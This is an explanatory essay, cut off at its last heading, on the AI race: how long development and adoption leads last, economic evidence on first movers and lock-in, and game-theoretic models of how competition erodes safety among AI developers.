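# The race to exploit AI models early: how long leads last and what competition does to caution

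## What the race is and what "existential" means here

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and put them to use before rivals do. The leading builders in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; in China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Far more companies and public bodies build no models and only have to decide how fast to use those built by others. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Goldman Sachs expects spending on the expansion of AI to pass $7 trillion over five years. The builders will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

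People who talk about an AI race usually have in mind a reason to compete. President Trump's version, in a post that Mills quotes, is "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The full argument is a chain of four claims.

### The argument in four claims

1. *Advantage.* Whoever uses a strong model can do things that others cannot do, or cannot do as fast or as cheaply.
2. *Head start.* At first only a few actors have such a model or make full use of it.
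3. *Lock-in.* Those few turn their early advantage into dominance that lasts.
4. *Haste.* Those who fear losing everything by coming late therefore take less care.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, applies nearly the whole chain to states. It describes a limited "window of opportunity" in which American policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then a durable lead. It also warns that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic proposes widening the lead so that no competitor is close enough to race against. Anthropic itself competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. Writing for OpenAI, Osborne (2026) makes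 a parallel argument about countries that mainly use AI in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warning that the laggards risk falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse".

Advantage is the easiest of the four to support. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

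Some users can get a head start because access to a model is restricted, or because others who have the model do little with it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to its launch partners and just over 40 other organisations. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes the second case, calling the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang". OpenAI measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer, among subscribers to the same paid plan. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Even among active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis.

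These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because heavy users of almost anything use several times as much as the typical user, and token counts measure computation, which may or may not benefit the customer. A survey of chief executives by the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) comes closer to measuring benefit. In it, 12% said AI had delivered both lower costs and higher revenue. Few firms may have learned to exploit AI, or AI may not yet offer most firms very much, and the survey result fits both explanations equally well.

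The case for racing depends most on the claim of lock-in, but the sources that assert it offer the least evidence for it. OpenAI's comparison of countries finds that leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens per subscriber as lagging ones. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether a country that lags today will still lag in five years, which makes "difficult to reverse" a forecast.

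Haste requires only a belief in lock-in, so directors who wrongly think that latecomers can't survive will cut the same corners as directors who are right about it. The argument may therefore be bad advice and still be a good prediction of how people behave. Each company may also privately prefer that everyone slow down. An analyst interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* thinks the American labs see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

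### Two races

The *development race* is the competition between AI companies, or states, to build the strongest model first. The race is visible in Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose among models from different companies. The most-used model there changed nearly every month in 2025, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

The *adoption race* is the competition between users of AI to put existing models to work before their rivals do. OpenAI describes a Dutch general practitioner, Fleurique Franke, whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients. Franke built customised versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients. She checks and personalises each draft, and saves an estimated third of her time. Doctors' practices face little competition, but an accountancy firm that saved time this way could lower its prices or take on more clients while a competitor's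 staff still wrote every letter themselves. The firm would keep this advantage until the competitor bought the same subscription.

The two races differ in who can enter and in what caution involves. The economist Michael Spence observes that model development happens largely in the United States and China, whereas diffusion "can and must take place everywhere". Developers exercise caution by testing a model before release and building safeguards into it, while adopters do so mostly by checking the output, protecting data and limiting what the software may do unsupervised.

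It is therefore consistent to want the race to develop AI to slow down and the race to adopt it to speed up. In September 2026, shortly after AI company employees and then the heads of the leading labs called for slower development, Lichtenberg (2026) complained in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that companies were adopting AI far too slowly. Anthropic calls for faster adoption in democracies in its paper on China, while its chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to limit the growth of capabilities to a pace that work on risks can match. Evidence that developers have become careless is thus not evidence that hospitals or banks have, and a firm's profit from adopting AI early does not show that its supplier was wise to hurry.

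### Leads and how rivals close them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. Graylin notes that some small Alibaba models, which run on an iPhone, perform about as well as frontier models did a year earlier.

Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers send their questions to the developer's servers and never hold the model itself. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. This difference matters for both races because once one developer of open-weight models catches up, everyone with adequate computers does too, and the developer cannot recall the model. According to Anthropic, users can also remove any safeguards the model has.

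The *catch-up lag* is the time between one actor reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. Its length depends on how capability is measured. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios takes this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. It may be, but general benchmarks and dangerous cyber skills are different measures, so China could have rivalled the US on the benchmarks while still being months behind in cyber.

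In a *winner-take-most* contest, a small lead brings a much larger share of the reward. A *first-mover advantage* is a gain from moving early that remains after others have followed. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one idea. If the best model on Cursor drew most of the use each month, but a different company had the best model the next month, the contest would be winner-take-most with no first-mover advantage. In a market with room for many firms, an early firm that signs a few customers to long contracts has a modest first-mover advantage, but the contest isn't winner-take-most. The full argument for racing requires both, because the prize must be large and the early winner must be able to keep it.

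### Two meanings of "existential"

An *existential competition* is one in which the loser does not expect to survive as a firm or as an independent state. Dallas Dolen, who leads PwC's American technology practice, uses "existential" in this sense in *AI and intelligence* (2025), from the blog Fanatical Futurist. He thought companies such as Meta and Microsoft probably saw the AI boom as an "existential moment", in which cost is no longer the main consideration for anyone with enough money.

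Many executives in other industries also fear for their companies. In a PwC survey cited in the World Economic Forum's *Reinvention in a fragmenting world* (2026), nearly four in ten chief executives said their company would not be viable in ten years on its current path. This is limited evidence of an AI race, because the question was not about AI alone and a firm that must change within ten years does not necessarily have to change before its rivals.

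For states, the corresponding idea is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A country that believes a rival is about to gain one has reason to think it could lose its independence.

*Existential risk* threatens humanity as a whole. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations reports this warning and says that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with it. An existential competition leaves a winner, but a disaster on this scale would kill the winner too, so coming first is no protection against it.

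People who fear losing the competition want to go faster, while people who fear the disaster want to go slower, and many in the industry fear both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. On this view, existential competition is a cause of existential risk. A company can be wrong about the competition and right about the risk, or the reverse, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

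### A short window and a lasting lead

Head start and lock-in sit uneasily together. If rivals catch up quickly, the leader has little time in which to become dominant. A *window* is the period in which some actors can use a capability that their rivals lack or have not yet put to use, and a little arithmetic shows how easily it closes. Suppose that rivals obtain a model as good as the leader's after a lag of *L* months. The leader needs *u* months to work its model into daily operations, and the rivals, once they have theirs, need *v* months. The leader's window then lasts

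*L* + *v* − *u* months.

If a leader is three months ahead but takes nine months to reorganise its work, while its rivals take six, it has no window. Slow organisations are common. Graylin says, for example, that certifying a model for classified American military work can take more than twelve months. If everybody can buy the same model on the same day, *L* is zero and the window is *v* − *u*, the difference in how long the two sides take to learn to use it. That is the usual situation in the adoption race, so adopters can have long windows even when developers have short ones.

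The window by itself yields only a temporary gain. For dominance to last, the leader must use the window to obtain something that rivals cannot copy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and that progress was then limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Patched flaws stay patched after others obtain an equally capable model, but any that remain unpatched become a liability. The head start therefore left a lasting gain only as far as the slower human work kept up, and that gain was security, which is some way short of dominance.

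*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, names two things that usually decide whether an innovator keeps the benefit: control over the knowledge it has created, and specialised assets that newcomers need and incumbents can ration. Another reply to the arithmetic is specific to AI. If a leading model helps to build its successor, the leader may start the next round before rivals have finished the last, so that the window never closes. A constant three-month lag would then matter more each year, because more progress would fit into it. Believers in a decisive lead and their critics disagree mainly about whether development works like this.

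### Positions and kinds of evidence

The first camp holds that a lead may be decisive. Anthropic argues this for states, though it rejects the image of a finish line. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls the contest "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China and says other countries are not in it.

Others think that models are becoming interchangeable, so cheap ones will be good enough for most work. An investor quoted by Axios expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

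A third view is that later adopters do better. The nearest historical case comes from a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. According to UBS's summary, the book shows how Britain's early lead in steam power gave way to American and German dominance. That example supports spreading a technology widely over inventing it first, though, and a country could do both early.

Finally, some people see the race itself as the danger. Axios quotes OpenAI employee Leo Gao as telling the public, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

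No single method can settle all these questions. Economic theory gives the conditions under which a lead lasts, but whether AI meets them has to be checked separately. Researchers can use a formal model to check whether haste follows from stated assumptions about prizes and disasters, and which assumption produces it, but not how strong the effect is among real people. In laboratory experiments, volunteers play a game based on such a model while researchers change one condition at a time, though the volunteers risk only small sums of money. Field experiments study real firms but answer a narrower question. Suppose researchers tell a random half of a group of managers how many competitors use AI, and those managers then adopt more of it than the others. The researchers have found *strategic complementarity*, which means that one actor's wish to do something rises when others do it, but they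 haven't shown that adopting AI is profitable.

Measurements of models and markets bear directly on how long rivals take to catch up and whether early users keep their gains, but they are prone to selection effects. PwC reports that companies which have scaled AI on strong foundations are pulling ahead, though these companies might well have done so without AI. Case reports can show that a particular release was careless, but blaming competition requires knowing what the same company would have done without rivals. Testimony from executives and staff is the most direct evidence of motive, which matters a good deal when the claim is about fear. However, the witnesses have interests. Graylin points out that the most vocal believers in a decisive advantage are labs and investors who would gain from lighter regulation and more public money. Scholars of rivalry between states can draw on history,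 such as the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but they have few cases, and in none of them did the weapon help to design its successor.

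## When an early lead lasts and when it fades

Economists have long studied whether companies profit from being first, mostly by looking at ordinary products such as razors and coffee. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) reviewed the early research in *First Movers Advantages* and found three ways in which a pioneer can stay ahead. Its technology may remain better because it learns from experience or wins a research race. It may acquire scarce assets before its rivals. Switching to a latecomer may also be costly for its customers.

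Latecomers have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait to see which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may give them another chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may be too committed to its existing way of working to respond. All of this applies to AI, where network effects could also preserve a lead, as could using AI to build better AI faster.

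### What can keep a leader ahead

A firm that has made more of something can usually make it more cheaply. An AI developer that has trained many large models knows which methods fail, and it learns to serve customers at lower cost by serving millions of them. The advantage weakens when staff leave for a competitor or the developer publishes its methods.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a firm builds a product on a developer's AI model and learns that AI model's strengths and failings as customers use the product. This knowledge makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, which helps the firm get ahead of its own rivals. But it may be worth little with another developer's AI model, so it also ties the firm to its supplier.

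Such ties are *switching costs*, and they let a supplier keep customers after a rival has matched its product. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises the standard theory, in which sellers "invest then harvest" by offering good terms at first and charging more once customers can't easily leave. The developer in Xu and colleagues' analysis does this only when customers learn a great deal from use. It then sets a low fee so that they use the model heavily and become reluctant to leave. When customers learn less, it charges a high fee from the start. It then either lets them go when a competitor arrives or keeps them by publishing less about its model, since published information also helps them adapt a competitor's. Customers are harder to keep if they can apply their experience to a competitor's model.

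How much experience carries over in practice is uncertain. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how shared standards for connecting AI models to other software make switching easier, while a supplier that stores a customer's data and its system's accumulated memory makes leaving harder. Favourite models on the code editor Cursor change quickly, which suggests that switching models is easy, but users may be slower to give up Cursor itself. For a firm adopting AI, the difficulty of switching is partly a reason to wait, since those who commit first may choose the wrong supplier.

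A leader can also secure what its followers need, such as computing power. OpenAI was first to a mass market, but it didn't own the computing power it needed and had to promise much of the reward to Microsoft, which owned data centres. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how this happened. ChatGPT passed 100 million users by January 2023, but by some estimates it cost $700,000 a day to run. That month Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, gained the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment.

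Firms that only use AI can rent computing power, so their scarce inputs are data and expert staff. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) advise most of these firms to rent the AI model and own the means of checking its work. They argue that a stock of finished contracts or reports gives little protection because general models will learn to produce similar ones. Records of experts' corrections, near misses and the reasons why a senior engineer blocked a release are harder to reproduce. The argument is theoretical, without measurements to support it. It implies that long experience in a trade is a greater advantage than adopting AI first, although early adopters start recording the AI's mistakes sooner.

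A product has *network effects* when each user benefits from others using it, as with telephones. Chatbots have few direct network effects, because a lawyer gets no better answer when another lawyer asks the same model. Corrigan describes an indirect effect: a better system attracts more users, and their activity provides data to improve it further. That loop matters less if developers can train on data generated by other models, as DeepSeek reportedly did. Among firms that use AI, network effects mainly help those that already had them, such as online marketplaces, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to erode some of those effects. Software agents can fill a new marketplace with listings and compare prices across several marketplaces, though they can't easily copy a long record of settled disputes.

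### How a small lead becomes lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur wrote the classic account of lock-in. He introduces it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers happen to keep to one side, the others have a reason to join them. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

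The mathematical version has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but both value a technology more as more people adopt it. Suppose each type's preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. Someone who prefers A will still choose A when B is 50 adopters ahead, because B's lead is worth only 5 points. When B is more than 100 ahead, its lead outweighs that preference, and everyone chooses B from then on. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead changes at random. A technology that starts with a lead of 50 has a 75% chance of taking the rest of the market.

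Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily undo lock-in. People's expectations about what others will choose can make it more likely.

The result depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI. In Arthur's analysis, buyers choose only once, whereas many AI customers can choose again next month. Nobody owns the technologies, so the losing side can't cut its price, as an AI developer could. Popularity can also make a technology worse. In Arthur's example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. A popular AI model could likewise become slow or expensive if its developer runs short of chips. When popularity lowers the value of both technologies, they end up sharing the market.

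### What happened to pioneers

Lock-in is possible in theory, and most early studies found that pioneers did very well in practice, with about 30% of their markets. These studies relied on surveys of existing businesses, and Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the surveys had missed the pioneers that failed. They searched old periodicals and books for the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. Their main figures cover the 36 categories in which they could identify that firm.

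Of those 36 pioneers, 17 had failed (47%) and only four still led their markets (11%). Their average market share was 10%, counting each failure as zero. Leaving out the failures raises the average to 19%, even though no firm's share has changed. Golder and Tellis think this effect, called *survivorship bias*, explains about half the difference between their 10% and the surveys' 30%.

Much of the rest probably comes from firms that misremember their own history. In the main survey database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before Miller Lite.

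Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53% of them still led. This doesn't show that firms should wait, because pioneers were identified by when they entered and early leaders by the success they had already achieved. A fair comparison would include all the other firms that entered at the same time as the early leaders and disappeared. The figures do support the claims that being first is not enough and that leading when a market takes off is a considerable advantage. Someone who wants to race in AI could accept both points and say that the market is taking off now.

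The study measured market share, not profit, so some of the failed pioneers may have made good money first. Its categories were not a random sample, but Golder and Tellis deliberately included some with famous pioneers, which should have made pioneers look better. The most useful finding for AI may be that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods, against 28% in non-durable goods such as detergent. Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change in durables. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) also identifies innovation as one way for latecomers to overtake pioneers. AI changes faster than dishwashers did, which is some reason to expect its pioneers to be vulnerable, but there is no sample of AI industries to test this.

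### Why a laggard gives up, or doesn't

Some contests have a single prize and end when someone wins it. The standard example is a patent race, which in theory a tiny lead can settle before it has properly begun. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how, using a model of two firms in which one starts slightly earlier. Both pay the same monthly cost for research, and each firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue alone, but if both continue until the end, both should expect to lose money.

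The other firm then drops out at once, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. The leader always has more experience, so it will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that the leader won't quit, so the follower will have to. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to spend anything now.

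This changes if the follower can *leapfrog*, or move into the lead. If the research has two stages, for example, the firm that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which may then be the one to quit. Leapfrogging is also possible when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can pull ahead before the leader responds. In both cases close rivals compete hard, and only a firm that has fallen far behind gives up.

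Later models allowed firms to vary their effort. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found similarly in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that both firms step up their research if the follower draws level. A lead can therefore grow simply because the follower is discouraged. These results give some support to Anthropic's proposal to widen the American lead, but it would work only if the follower couldn't leapfrog the leader. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might let it catch up.

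AI development looks more like the races in which a follower can leapfrog the leader. New methods arrive in steps, and companies hide much of their progress. The second-best model also earns money, unlike the second application for a patent. Chinese developers kept going when they were months behind, as one would expect if leapfrogging is possible or second place is worth having. The patent race is a poor guide for firms that only use AI, since the second firm to automate its bookkeeping still saves money.

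### How racing uses up the prize

A firm can win the race to adopt a new technology and be no better off than the loser. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyse two firms deciding when to adopt. Adoption becomes cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. In equilibrium, as Steg (2016) explains in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, the first firm adopts so early that being first is worth no more than being second.

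Suppose two firms are deciding when to adopt a technology. The best time to be first is month 12, when being first is worth $10 million and being second $4 million. Neither firm wants to be second, so each would rather adopt in month 11 than let the other adopt in month 12. But then the other would rather adopt in month 10. This continues until the added cost of adopting early uses up the $6 million advantage, and being first is also worth only $4 million.

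Fudenberg and Tirole found that the argument doesn't hold in general with more than two firms. Two firms may also both adopt late if the gain from moving first is small enough. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014) found in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* that competition can become a waiting game in which each firm hopes to imitate the other, and that this is more likely when demand is uncertain.

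Both patterns are plausible for firms adopting AI. Tools keep getting better and cheaper, so an early adopter pays more for worse tools, while a firm that waits can learn from others which uses work. Developers face the same problem when they buy chips before they have customers for them. All these models include only the financial cost of haste and omit the risk of a disaster.

### A rival who is always six months behind

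People often disagree about whether a lead is growing because they measure it differently. Suppose capability doubles every six months and a rival is always six months behind. The leader starts at 2 and the rival at 1.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Gap | Rival's wait to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 months |
| 24 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 6 months |
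| 36 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 6 months |

The rival always has half the leader's capability. The absolute gap grows from 1 to 64 in three years, yet the rival always takes the same time to match any capability the leader reaches. So the lead hasn't grown when measured in time, even though it has become enormous when measured in capability. The

 capability gap also depends on the scale, because if we counted doublings, the leader would always be exactly one ahead.

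Whether an early lead lasts depends on how capability turns into rewards. Some rewards depend on the gap between two sides because they compete directly, as when an attacker's AI searches for flaws in software that a defender's AI is trying to protect. The leader's advantage in the example stays the same if the result depends on the ratio of the two sides' capabilities, but grows every year if it depends on the absolute difference. Developers' rewards also depend on the gap when customers always want the best available model.

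Other rewards depend on how long the rival takes to reach the same capability. Suppose that a capability of 8 is enough to translate contracts reliably, and that a firm earns $1 million a month while it is the only one offering this service. The leader gets there in month 12 and the rival in month 18, so the leader earns $6 million from its head start. If another service needs a capability of 128, the leader again has six months alone, from month 36 to month 42, and earns more than before only if the new market is larger. Once both firms can translate contracts well enough, a growing gap in capability earns the leader nothing extra in that market. Most office uses of AI are probably like this.

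A leader will not necessarily pull away once AI helps to build better AI. Suppose that a developer's speed depends only on how good its current AI is, and that a rival is six months behind the leader. The rival will always move at the speed the leader had six months earlier, so it will stay exactly six months behind, however fast progress becomes.

Faster progress widens the capability gap between the leader and its rival even if the time lag stays the same. If capability doubled every month instead of every six months, a six-month lag would leave the leader with 64 times the rival's capability instead of twice. Rewards that depend on the gap would therefore be far larger, and the leader would have more new capabilities that the rival lacked at any one time. For the lag itself to grow, the leader needs another advantage, such as profits it can use to buy chips that the rival then can't get.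 The lag shrinks if the rival can learn from the leader's publications, former staff or products. Firms that only use AI would share in the faster progress if developers kept selling them their best models, but a developer might prefer to keep those for itself.

### When a short window is enough

A head start of a few months can decide a market if the leader reaches the tipping point before its rival's product catches up. In the example based on Arthur's work, the market tipped once one side was more than 100 adopters ahead. A leader that gains 20 adopters a month on its rival is 60 ahead after three months. If the rival's product catches up then and buyers arrive at random again, the leader has an 80% chance of taking the rest of the market. After six months, it would be 120 ahead and certain to take the rest.

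Those odds hold only if customers stay. When capability doubles every six months, a customer who stays with a supplier that is six months behind gives up half the available capability, so switching would have to be very difficult or expensive for the supplier to keep that customer. The leader's position is safer if it also uses the window to get something the rival can't buy later, such as scarce chips or unusual data, and if no new method lets the rival jump ahead. Some prizes, such as a patent, a long exclusive contract or the chance to disable a competitor with an attack, need no tipping point because they go once to whoever is ahead at the time.

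A firm that only uses AI will find it harder to turn a short lead into dominance, unless its market already tends towards a single winner. A new online marketplace with three months' exclusive use of a better model might sign up enough buyers and sellers that later marketplaces struggled to attract either. An accountancy firm with the same three months would win some clients, but once its competitors caught up, it would keep only those who found switching too much trouble.

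## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Models of patent races and early adoption include only the financial cost of rushing. Other models add the chance that a rushed AI project ends in disaster. These models describe a few competing developers, not the companies that buy from them, and nobody has measured most of the quantities they use.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, which is also one of the simplest. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. When μ is high, differences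 in capability affect who wins much more than lowering safety does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All five start with full safety, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the expected gain is also 0.005. The team would have won one time in five anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, so the expected loss is only 0.002. It therefore makes the cut, and the others do the same until all have reached 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60%. They stop there because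 winning is now worth only 0.4 more than losing, since a rival's AI would probably have failed too. The gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.002, which no longer exceeds the loss.

With only two teams, neither would have made the first cut in safety. Each would have won half the time anyway, so the cut would have lost a team 0.005, as much as it gained. Adding teams raises the risk because each one expects to win less often and so loses less by making its own AI dangerous. Enmity raises the risk by making winning more important. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 would stop cutting safety at a level of 0.8.

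Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 2, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

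Knowledge adds to the danger because a team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it gambles. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing *s* − Δ or lower, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore stays out only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

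Adding teams or giving them more information can sometimes lower the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Letting teams know everyone's capability, rather than only their own, can also be safer when skill and enmity both matter little.

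### More firms with the same resources

In that model, safety slows development because of the scoring rule. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) bases the conflict on limited resources. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work at least as well as people, have less left for safety when they put more into speed. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

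Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

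A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a safe win is worth 20 to the winning firm, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 30% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. A firm that stays out while two others race can expect −30, because it shares the danger and has no chance of the prize. If it joins and wins one time in three, it can expect about −25. Joining is the better choice, although all three firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

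This could explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible, though it doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere. It also gives a firm a selfish reason to support regulation, since being cautious puts it at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must follow the same rules.

The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety, though more resources always bring AGI sooner. With few competitors, a richer firm may spend enough of the money on safety to make AGI less dangerous, but in a crowded market the extra money makes it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers.

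### When holding back pays

Firms in these two models choose once and can't react to each other. A real lab can slow down for a few months, see what its competitors do, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability, *A*, grows at the speed it chooses. Safety research advances separately at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and sets the safety threshold, which is the highest level of capability that is safe at any given time.

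The danger depends on *D*, the distance by which the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, is

λ(*D*) = 0 when *D* ≤ 0, and λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) when *D* > 0,

where λ₀ is a fixed minimum and φ is a further risk that may rise with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

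exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is above the threshold. Suppose that the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both *pace*, advancing only as fast as safety, they run no risk and their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). A stream of profits that grows steadily is worth its current level divided by the discount rate, *r*, minus the growth rate. Per unit of current profit, pacing is therefore worth

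1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate. Racing is worth

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

This condition compares what the firms earn if both pace with what they earn if both race. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point, meaning that neither firm can gain by abandoning it. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, so the firms may still race.

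Racing persists for so long because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both slow down, each gains less from its own progress (α) but is also harmed less by its rival's (β), so its net loss depends on α − β. When a leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the harm from the rival's progress doesn't shrink, so the leader's loss depends on α alone.

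In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, which gives limits of 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing. Both firms would be better off pacing, but they will race if each expects the other to. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value, and the limits still apply.

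A more dangerous technology therefore makes restraint easier, as do faster safety research and greater patience. A slightly dangerous technology produces a race that both firms want, but that race may still be bad for everyone else, because a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about the harm to society.

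Even a pacing strategy can't lead to safe development if AI is already far beyond the threshold. The danger would continue for so long while safety caught up that the leader prefers to race. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it early.

### What rivals can see

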